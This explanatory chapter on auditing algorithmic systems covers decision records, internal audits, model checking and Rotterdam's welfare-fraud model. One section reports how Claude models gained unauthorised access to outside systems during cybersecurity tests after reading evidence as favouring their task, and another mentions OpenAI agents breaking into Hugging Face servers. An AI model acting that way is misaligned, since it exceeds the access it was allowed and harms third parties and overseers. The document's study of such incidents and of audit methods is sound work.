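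An agent's stated reason is therefore an account, and an auditor can test it in two ways. If the agent says that 0.7 keeps visits below 150 a month, the auditor can test that justification, whoever proposed it, by counting the visits. To test whether the limit caused the choice, the auditor can restore the original files and instructions, change the limit from 150 to 300, and run the agent again several times. If the agent usually still chooses 0.7, the limit probably did not determine its choice. If it usually moves to 0.5, which would produce 300 visits, the stated reason becomes more credible.

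The second test works only if the city has saved the instructions, the files the agent could read and the exact model version, and that version is still available. The saved session is useful evidence even without a new run. If the agent never opened the file containing the visit limit, and the instructions didn't mention the limit, the agent almost certainly did not base its choice on it.

Several projects now record decisions that people and AI systems make together. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes TRACE, a tool that records whether a person or an AI system proposed an approach, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the researchers accepted, revised or rejected it. Five research projects at the University of California, Berkeley have used it. Its records could show an auditor, for example, that people accepted all 200 of an agent's suggestions, which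 would raise doubts about how closely they had reviewed them.

ADRs4AI, a set of tools for keeping decision records, publishes a complete example from a real project about how to correct historical records without losing what people had previously believed. An AI model wrote the recommendation, its reasons, its level of confidence and a "falsifier", a description of what would prove the recommendation wrong. The falsifier is a good addition to any decision record. The project's founder then approved the recommendation from a phone, replying with only the name of the option.

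That record is good evidence of what the founder approved, but not of why. The founder may have agreed with every argument, had a different reason, or trusted the model without reading further. This hardly matters for a minor technical choice. But if an AI model had drafted record 14, the head of benefits should have added at least a sentence in their own words and noted any disagreement with the draft.

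Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 3), observes that scientific journals ask whether researchers used AI, but not which of their choices it influenced. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, so Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly says that a brief disclosure is often enough when AI corrects grammar, but when AI affects the substance of the work, it calls for a structured record that includes how people checked the output.

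A short record of important choices would take much less work than handing over every prompt, and keeping it during the work would leave less room for a flattering account afterwards. It would still depend on researchers noticing which choices the AI had shaped. A researcher who asks a model for five research topics can easily record which one they picked, but it is harder to record the topics the model never suggested, because the researcher may never have thought of them.

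## Conducting an internal audit

The people who build a system usually also write its datasheets, training records and decision records. In an internal audit, other employees of the organisation check those records, test the system and advise on whether to launch it. Raji and colleagues proposed a five-stage audit method called SMACTR: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They warn that the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

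### The five stages

The auditors judge the system against principles that the organisation has already declared, such as fairness, safety and privacy. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, but think the principles can guide an audit until better standards exist. They illustrate the method with an imaginary consulting firm and its two clients. One client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, and the other, Happy-Go-Lucky, wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. These examples show how an audit should work, but they aren't evidence that audits prevent harm.

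The last column of the table spells out decisions that the paper mostly leaves implicit.

| Stage | Who does what | Documents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team states what it wants to build. Auditors examine the purpose, similar systems elsewhere and the people it could affect. They hardly touch the system. | Product team: a requirements document and a statement of principles. Auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment. | Whether the idea is acceptable, and which harms to investigate |
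| Mapping | Auditors find out who built each part, interview them and read the project's history. They begin a list of possible failures. | A map of the people involved, a diagram of the system, interview notes, a first failure analysis | Which failures to test first |
| Artifact collection | Auditors work through a checklist of expected records, and the product team supplies them. | The checklist, datasheets and model cards | Whether the records are complete enough to continue |
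| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks. | Test results and a chart that ranks the risks | Which risks conflict with the principles |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles and plan fixes with the engineers. Leaders consider the findings. | A final risk analysis, a plan of fixes, the collected project history and a summary report | Launch, fix or stop |

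Raji and colleagues recommend that the ethical review include independent experts and members of groups the system might harm, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after they give a first opinion, whether they might come to regret it.

The method leaves the organisation to decide which systems to audit and how good a result has to be. If a model makes more errors for one group than another, the engineers will want to know how small the gap must become. Raji and colleagues say only that the field could develop limits like those in safety engineering, so auditors have to agree on a limit themselves. They should do so before they see any results, when nobody yet knows which limit the system would pass.

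### Ranking what could go wrong in a photo booth

Engineers in aerospace and medical devices use failure modes and effects analysis, a structured list of the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. Auditors write one by asking the people who know the product best what could go wrong at every step.

The table applies this to Happy-Go-Lucky's booth. Raji and colleagues mention or imply most of these failures, but all the numbers in this example are invented. Severity runs from 1 (a brief annoyance) to 5 (lasting harm to a person), and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain).

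| Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth misses the smiles of some groups more often than others | Customers pay, get no picture and feel excluded | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The booth never takes a picture of people who don't smile for photographs | It excludes some autistic people, and people whose culture expects a serious face | 3 | 3 | 9 |
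| The booth keeps images of faces after customers leave | Customers lose control of their pictures, which somebody could steal | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The booth takes a picture when nobody is smiling | The customer wastes a print | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The owner uses the smile scores to rate customers' moods | The owner draws wrong conclusions about people who never agreed to this | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying the ratings gives a quick order for testing, but the scores can mislead. The last two failures both score 4, although one is a frequent nuisance and the other a rare but serious misuse. Nobody has measured whether a severity of 4 is four times as bad as a severity of 1. The auditors therefore add a rule that any failure with a severity of 4 or 5 needs a safeguard before launch, whatever its score.

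The likelihoods are guesses at this stage, and the auditors revise them after testing.

### Testing a small group

Before the test, the auditors and Happy-Go-Lucky agree that the booth may miss at most 10% of smiles in any group. They also write down what each outcome will lead to:

- Launch if the evidence shows that every group is within the limit and every severe failure has a safeguard.
- Fix and test again if a group is not clearly within the limit but the engineers have a promising remedy.
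- Stop if nobody has a workable remedy, or if the possible harm is too great to accept at any error rate the team can reach.

They then run the detector on 1,000 photographs of smiling people, with these invented results:

| Group | Photographs | Smiles missed | Share missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
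| Darker-skinned men | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 8.5% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 8 | 16.0% | 8.3% to 28.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.4% |

The overall figure looks good because the detector does worst on the group with the fewest photographs. But a share based on 50 photographs is also uncertain, and the confidence interval shows by how much. The table uses the Wilson method, which suits small groups:

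limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share missed, n is the number of photographs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For darker-skinned women, p is 0.16 and n is 50, so the limits are (0.1984 ± 0.1086) ÷ 1.0768, or 8.3% and 28.5%. The simpler method in many textbooks can mislead badly with small groups. If the detector had missed none of the 50 smiles, that method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the detector never fails. The Wilson method would give 0% to 7.1%.

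The agreed limit of 10% lies inside the interval for darker-skinned women, so the test hasn't proved that the booth either breaks the limit or keeps to it. This result doesn't meet the rule for launching, which requires evidence that every group is within the limit. The whole interval would have to lie below 10%.

The auditors also made a mistake by not calculating how many photographs they needed before collecting any. With only 50, a single missed smile would have put the top of the interval at 10.5%, so the detector could have passed only with a perfect score.

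The engineers look for a cause in the training data. Raji and colleagues base their imagined detector on CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photographs, which they describe as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. These figures are almost certainly swapped. An engineer who trusted them would add photographs of the wrong group, so the engineers should recount a sample of the data before planning a fix.

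Happy-Go-Lucky's engineers retrain the detector with more photographs of darker-skinned women. The auditors test it on 400 new photographs from this group, and it misses 24 smiles, or 6%, with an interval from 4.1% to 8.8%. They also retest the other groups, since retraining can change results unintentionally, and all are still within the limit.

Better training data can't help a customer who doesn't smile, so the company adds an ordinary button and leaves the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. It also deletes each image after printing and stops the booth from storing smile scores. The auditors now recommend launching the booth.

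For the child-abuse tool, the same error rates could lead to the opposite decision. Raji and colleagues note that a false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Users could not undo either harm by pressing a button in the product. Raji and colleagues say the firm might have to pause or cancel the project, depending partly on whether its team can make the necessary fixes.

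### What interviews add to the files

Auditors interview people mainly to learn what nobody wrote down. Raji and colleagues recommend talking to a range of people close to development, because individually sensible decisions can cause harm in combination. The person who chose the photographs may not know how the person who set the threshold expected to use them. Interviews can also reveal the values behind a measure. A team that accepts more missed smiles in return for fewer wasted prints has decided whose inconvenience matters more, even if it regards the choice as purely technical.

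Suppose an engineer at Happy-Go-Lucky mentions that the team left out dim photographs because the labellers couldn't agree on them. The files contain only the well-lit faces and no record of the exclusion. The auditor now knows to test whether the system fails in dim light, since many booths are in dark bars.

The engineer could also be wrong. People forget, or sincerely give a reason they thought of only afterwards. They may protect a colleague or themselves, particularly if their manager is in the room or will read the notes. The auditor can also influence the answer by asking a leading question, such as "You tested it in dim light, didn't you?" Asking "How did you choose the photographs?" leaves room for an unexpected answer.

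An auditor can reduce these problems by interviewing people separately, asking what they did before asking why, and noting whether they saw something themselves or heard about it. The auditor should also ask for evidence to confirm each important statement, because watching somebody repeat a calculation is much better evidence than hearing that the result was fine. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a procedure in which auditors can request interviews and further documents, and the organisation may demonstrate the calculation behind a bias test it has already reported.

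### When records are missing

According to Raji and colleagues, auditors will sometimes find the documentation scattered across teams or missing. The auditors may be able to make the product team write it retrospectively, or they can write it themselves with the engineers' help.

When documents are missing, the auditor should record the gap as a finding before anyone writes replacements. Otherwise the final report may describe a complete set of documents, and nobody will learn that the team worked without them. The auditor can then look for originals in backups, email and the code's version history. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside examination of a partly published codebase, includes an inventory of dead ends, where the auditors could go no further because they had no access to engineers or undisclosed settings. An internal auditor who keeps a similar list can show leaders which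 conclusions lack support.

If the team does rebuild a record, it should mark it clearly. A label for Happy-Go-Lucky's dataset might read:

> The audit team reconstructed this record on November 3, 2026, eleven months after data collection. The number of excluded photographs (2,140) comes from the code history. The reason for excluding them comes from an interview with one engineer, and we found nothing to confirm it. We could not establish who approved the decision.

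Without the label, a reader would assume that the team had written down its reasons at the time and had therefore thought about them. A later auditor might also take the document as independent confirmation of the engineer's story, although both come from the same person's memory. Because people tend to judge their own work kindly, an auditor who writes a missing document should ask somebody else to assess it.

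Some gaps in the documentation should delay a launch. For example, if the team can't say where its test photographs came from, some of them may also have been in the training data, which would make every error rate in the audit too low. The team can replace those photographs in a few weeks. If the team has forgotten why it made a choice, a delay won't recover the reason, so the auditor should record the reason as "unknown" and ask whether the choice is defensible today.

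### Two pilot audits

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) tests a related procedure on two real systems. The audit has three phases (planning, fieldwork and reporting) adapted from ordinary audits of information systems. Auditors first mark which stages of a system's life they can examine, then choose questions for those stages from a checklist based on European Commission guidance. Members of the research consortium that developed the procedure supplied the systems, so the pilots fall somewhere between internal and external audits.

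| | Calibration system | Robot vision system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends settings for a safety component, from which an engineer chooses | Watches an elderly person during rehabilitation exercises, and stops the exercise if the person's face shows pain |
| Stage | Almost ready for the market | Early research |
| Who took part with the auditors | The product owner, the lead machine learning developer and the lead designer of the user interface | The project lead, a robotics researcher and the ethicists who had assessed the project earlier |
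| Main obstacle | Some of the data and earlier models were no longer accessible | The team had not yet produced enough records to audit |
| Main findings | The interface didn't clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, and the system didn't log which one the engineer picked | The team needed to specify and document its data and models, and to demonstrate compliance with EU privacy law |

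The most useful recommendation from the calibration audit was to log the choices engineers made when using the system and check them later. The engineers were supposed to exercise their own judgement, but without a log, nobody could check whether they simply took the top recommendation every time. Benbouzid and colleagues also suggested shuffling the list to see whether engineers still picked the first item when a better one was further down. Neither test requires access to the model's internals, and an organisation could run both on almost any system that makes recommendations to people. Benbouzid and colleagues also advised the team to document what level of performance would be acceptable under different conditions, the same kind of limit that the SMACTR paper leaves open.

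The auditors left the calibration system's data pipeline out of the audit because it was part of an older system that had already received substantial scrutiny. This saved time, but an auditor who relies on an earlier review will also miss whatever that review missed. In the robot audit, they postponed questions about fairness until there was more evidence. That was probably unavoidable, though failing to recognise pain on some patients' faces could be among the most serious failures of such a robot.

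The audit of the robot project came too early to find much, while the other audit came too late to recover all the information. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start talking to developers early and return regularly, since late audits make it harder to find the causes of failures and raise the cost of complying with the law. They also propose checking whether a system is auditable at all before planning the audit. The early audit of the robot project could still be worthwhile, because the team could start keeping records while it remembered what to include.

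The pilots show that a small group can find practical problems in a real system by asking structured questions. They are weaker evidence that audits make products safer, because the paper reports the auditors' recommendations but does not follow the products afterwards. Benbouzid and colleagues also warn that auditors depend heavily on the audited organisation's own specifications, and so may miss the same problems it does.

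### A developer's review of its own records

Reviews by large AI developers can cover far more material. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic relied mainly on the transcripts, which contain each model's written reasoning and its actions.

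The review shows how hard it can be to find the relevant records. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Those tests contained a fourth incident. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, although Claude could not catch any that the filter had missed.

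Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. Its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. This mistook the models' account of their behavior for its cause, a distinction that also applies to decision records. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

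To look for the cause, the researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the transcript of the most serious incident to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also went back to points in the transcript, changed the evidence and ran the model again. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier.

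Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had recklessly accepted the risk of harm. The company could run the experiments only because it still had the full transcripts and the models.

The researchers also questioned the model and ran into some of the same problems as auditors who interview people. Its answers varied with the wording of the question. Normally, 13% of its answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but it is a good reason to ask the same question in several ways.

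Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and its staff could not check all the classifications by hand. They had not yet examined the fourth incident as closely as the others. The company's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A failure analysis has the same limit because it can rank only failures that somebody has thought of.

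Outsiders also have to trust that Anthropic described its own records fairly. It published the transcript of the most serious incident so others can check that part of the analysis. It also agreed to let METR investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

### Who the auditors answer to

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. An auditor whose bonus depends on the product's launch date has a reason to describe a serious problem as minor.

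*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, adopt a practice that banks and most listed companies already use. In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a team that evaluates how well the company manages its risks, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board of directors. Under the common Three Lines Model, the people who build and sell products are the first line and are responsible for the risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and they help and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of both for the board.

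Auditors in any of these positions could conduct a SMACTR audit. If the head of the photo-booth division appoints them, they can still test the detector well, but the division head can suppress their report. A team that reports to the board is harder to silence, though it may know less about the product.

Reporting lines at AI developers are not always clear from outside. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had distributed the work of its preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. A head of safety is normally part of management, so in Schuett's terms these researchers would belong to the second line under either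 account. They may do excellent work, but a board would still need someone else to tell it whether management was listening to them.

Schuett argues that internal audit could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those studies cover companies in general, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also lists three weaknesses: audits slow work down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last weakness may be the hardest to fix at a frontier developer, where few people outside the research teams understand the newest models.

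*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of how leaders make decisions. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence about its dangers, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance stay current longer and cost less to obtain. A company might, for instance, check twice a year whether executives follow its release rules, and repeat the technical tests for every new model.

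The timing of audits matters because major models appeared roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. At that rate, a company that audits yearly would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, with tighter restrictions on the most sensitive files. The specialists would add expertise and some independence, but each extra person with access to a model's parameters also increases the risk of theft. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but they can choose how to organise the work.

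Reporting to the board does not by itself let an auditor delay a launch. Raji and colleagues expect the audit to inform the launch decision, but leaders make it. This is reasonable because leaders are responsible for the product, but it also lets them quietly ignore a finding. A company can make that harder by holding any launch with an unresolved severe finding until a named executive accepts the risk in writing and the board receives a copy. An outsider judging an internal audit team should ask whether it has ever delayed a launch, and what happened to the people who asked for the delay.

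### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who check their employer's work may also fear for their jobs. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into servers at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

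OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said its work requires a high degree of trust. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR.

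The researchers dispute this. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI told him orally he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. It says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who dealt with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking information to the press about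 a type of model that is harder to monitor.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company that investigates security failures has good reason to restrict information about them, and a safety researcher could break those restrictions while acting in good faith. A company could also enforce a vague rule against people whose work has become inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which makes it harder to judge whether they broke any. An investigator would need the policies as they stood on each date, the relevant messages, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

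Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to auditors. Korbak et al. say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives have asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

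An internal audit team that reported to the board could have examined both accounts without depending on the managers who made the decision. Clearer rules would also help. Anthropic's agreement with METR expressly permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. If a company specifies before an investigation begins what employees may share, with whom and through which channels, employees can check the rules before they send a message, and the board can check them if somebody later objects.

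## Checking the records against the system itself

An auditor with a full set of records still has to check whether they describe the system that people use. Outsiders often can't do this. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and asked whether a reader could confirm each one from the information released with it alone. By Chaudhury's criteria, only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or the reader had no access to the material the developer had used. These claims may still be true, but readers have to take them on trust.

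### Four ways to check a claim

Suppose the invented city has recorded that it visits applicants who score above 0.70, that its model does not use nationality, and that it trained the model on a particular set of past cases. A reviewer can check these statements in four ways.

| Check | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | These files contain a certain step, or lack one that the documents describe | The city runs this code, or the model has learned an acceptable rule |
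| Rerun the training | The recorded code, data and settings produce this model | The data and the choices were sound |
| Query the model | The model does something that the documents rule out | The model never does it |
| Sample the data | Roughly what share of the entries is wrong | The data includes everyone it should |

A reviewer who reads the code and finds `threshold = 0.7` should look for every later use of that number. A settings file may replace it when the program starts, or another line may add points to some people's scores before the comparison. Even experts miss things when they read code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in code on which hundreds of thousands of web servers relied. Anyone could read that code, and many skilled programmers worked with it regularly, but the flaw was introduced in 2011 and nobody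 identified it until 2014.

Rerunning the training gives the clearest answer when the new model file has the same hash as the original. The hashes usually differ because training is often nondeterministic, so the reviewer has to compare what the two models do. Overall accuracy is a weak comparison, because two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. A better test is to compare the scores person by person and check whether the original differs from the reruns more than the reruns differ from one another.

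To test whether the model uses nationality, the reviewer submits the same application twice, changing only the nationality. If the score changes for even one pair, the city's statement is false. If the score never changes, the statement is probably true but remains unproven. When a reviewer runs n randomly chosen tests and finds no failure, the real failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 pairs with no change in score, the model could still fail on one application in 1,000. The test would also miss a postal code that stands in for nationality, because the postal code stays the same in both copies.

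A system can also behave differently when somebody tests it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, so regulators measured much lower emissions than the cars produced on the road.

Sampling the data means drawing entries at random and comparing them with the original case files. If the reviewer draws 200 of the city's 4,000 cases and finds 10 wrong labels, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 9.0%, or about 110 to 360 wrong labels in the whole dataset. A sample of the training data can't reveal people who aren't in it, so the reviewer should also draw cases from the city's register of investigations and check whether each one is in the data that reached the model. In the invented city, 310 of the 4,000 cases disappeared during cleaning. A random sample of 50 cases from the register would have had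 about a 98% chance of including at least one of the missing cases.

### A DNA program that dropped data

Reading the code is most useful when people wrote the whole rule themselves. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, was a program of this kind. It was statistical software and not machine learning, since its developers chose the formulas instead of having a computer derive a rule from examples. The city's medical examiner used it to compare a suspect's DNA with mixtures of several people's DNA from crime scenes. Its result was a likelihood ratio:

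likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, and jurors heard such figures at trials.

In 2016, a federal judge ordered the medical examiner's office to give the source code to a defendant's lawyers. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that left some DNA locations out of the calculation when the variants found there were, taken together, very common in the population. The documents describing the program had not mentioned this function. The court made the code public in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. The medical examiner's office stood by the program.

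Adams's discovery proved that the documentation was incomplete, but it did not show whether any particular result was wrong or whether the function tended to help or harm defendants. To find that out, somebody has to run the same samples with and without the function and compare the ratios.

### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

The code for a machine learning system contains much less of the rule. The code that trains the invented city's model would be the same whether the model had learned to treat self-employment as a warning sign or as a reassuring one. Partly for this reason, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; a draft of an article published in a law review in 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often not enough to show that a process is fair.

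They also point out that people can read a published rule and still wonder whether it was applied to them. Someone selected for a search at an airport may suspect that an official chose them on a whim. A log of what the program did doesn't remove the doubt, because other software on the same computer could have altered the program's behaviour. To rule that out, an observer would need the code, the input data and full details of the computer's environment, which organisations seldom release.

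Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often not necessary either. Tax authorities have good reason to hide how they choose whom to audit, since cheats would use the information. Cryptography lets an organisation prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. In the simplest method, a commitment, the invented city would put its threshold in a file, add a long random number, and publish a hash of the two before scoring anyone. If an applicant later sued, the city would give the judge the file and the random number to recompute the hash. A match would show that the city had not rewritten the rule after the complaint. Without the random number, anyone could discover the threshold by hashing the few plausible values, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, until 0.70 produced a match.

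A zero-knowledge proof would let the city prove that an applicant's score followed from the committed rule without showing the rule to anyone, even the judge.

These methods establish "procedural regularity", meaning that the organisation announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. Kroll and colleagues concede that this doesn't make the rules good. They also say that developers have to design a system for this kind of proof from the start, so a reviewer examining an old system will rarely be able to use these methods.

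In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Pauline Kim (2017) objected that technical tools can't prevent discrimination by themselves, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. The invented city could have proved mathematically that it had applied its rule to everyone, and the rule would still have penalised self-employed people because of how caseworkers had filled in their files. Somebody would have had to measure the results for different groups to notice this.

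Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more general criticism in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that the demand for transparency rests on the assumption that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and can then control it. They list ten ways this fails. For example, an organisation can hide important facts among many irrelevant ones, or a system can change so quickly that what an observer saw is already out of date. An observer who understands a system may also have no power to make anyone fix it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around a system as well as its software, because many of the system's effects come from how these work together.

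Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. People can understand a system through its purpose and design, and through its inputs, outputs and results, even when no one can follow every calculation. Kroll's position and the previous one both imply that a reviewer has to do something with a file of parameters before learning very much from it.

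### Taking apart Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is a good test of these arguments because reviewers received almost everything. The city built it with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021. The model gave each of about 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring 10% for investigation and investigated an average of about 1,000 of them a year. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators in their homes who reportedly counted toothbrushes.

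Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries in search of such a system. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what Rotterdam handed over. The first batch contained the code that trained the model, a list of its inputs and their importance, evaluations of its performance, and a handbook for data scientists. The city later provided documents describing the inputs and, after months of negotiation, released the trained model.

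Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It instead sent the journalists a web page with charts of each input, but the page's code contained the real data, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it under restricted access for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication. They never received the labels, which recorded who, according to the city, had committed fraud.

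The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, and it used 315 inputs. Someone could read all of the questions, perhaps 4,500 in total, and still not know whether the model put women at a disadvantage compared with men. So Braun and colleagues ran the model on people's data and compared the scores.

They used two tests. Statistical parity means that the model flags members of two groups at the same rate:

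P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

To test it, they scored the people in the training data and compared groups such as women and men. A difference could come from gender or from something that varies with gender, such as age. Controlled statistical parity requires equal rates among people who are alike in every other respect. To test that, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to female in one and male in the other, and scored both. Any difference then had to come from the gender entry.

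| Characteristic | People as they appear in the data | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement | The model flagged people who had not passed almost twice as often as those who had | More than 1.5 times as often |
| Parenthood | Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
| Gender | Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
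| Age | Older people had lower scores | Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559 |

The two columns measure different things. Most of the gap for parents disappeared in the controlled test, so the gap came mainly from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. The gender gap grew, which means that some other characteristic of the women in the data had partly hidden the model's penalty for being a woman. A reviewer who ran only one of the tests would have misjudged how the model treats either parents or women.

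Several small penalties could add up. When the journalists changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, the model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. In a test that gave everyone one of two profiles, it was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

The training data explained some of the model's weaknesses. People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients, so the data should have included around 880 of them, but it included only 52. Age was still by far the model's most important input. About half of the people in the data had a fraud label, while the city's random checks found a violation in only about 21% of recipients. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random, and Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists,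 called it "essentially random guessing."

Without the labels, Braun and colleagues could not calculate false positive rates, so they couldn't tell whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often than another. If young people really did commit more fraud, an accurate model would flag them more often. Changing one entry at a time can also produce improbable profiles, such as someone well over 60 with a small child. The team repeated its tests on artificial data, with mostly similar results. It had only the model from 2020 and 2021, although the city retrained it every year.

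The journalists list no decision records among the files, and several choices remained unexplained. The list of inputs shows that the model used caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance, but not why anyone expected appearance to predict fraud. Another input stored the recipient's language as a number, which was 0 for many people. The model flagged these people unusually often, and the city admitted that it did not know what the 0 meant.

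The city's code included a script that checked whether the model flagged people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The handbook never mentioned the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used it. The files don't show why. A reviewer who read only the code could reasonably have concluded that Rotterdam tested its model for bias.

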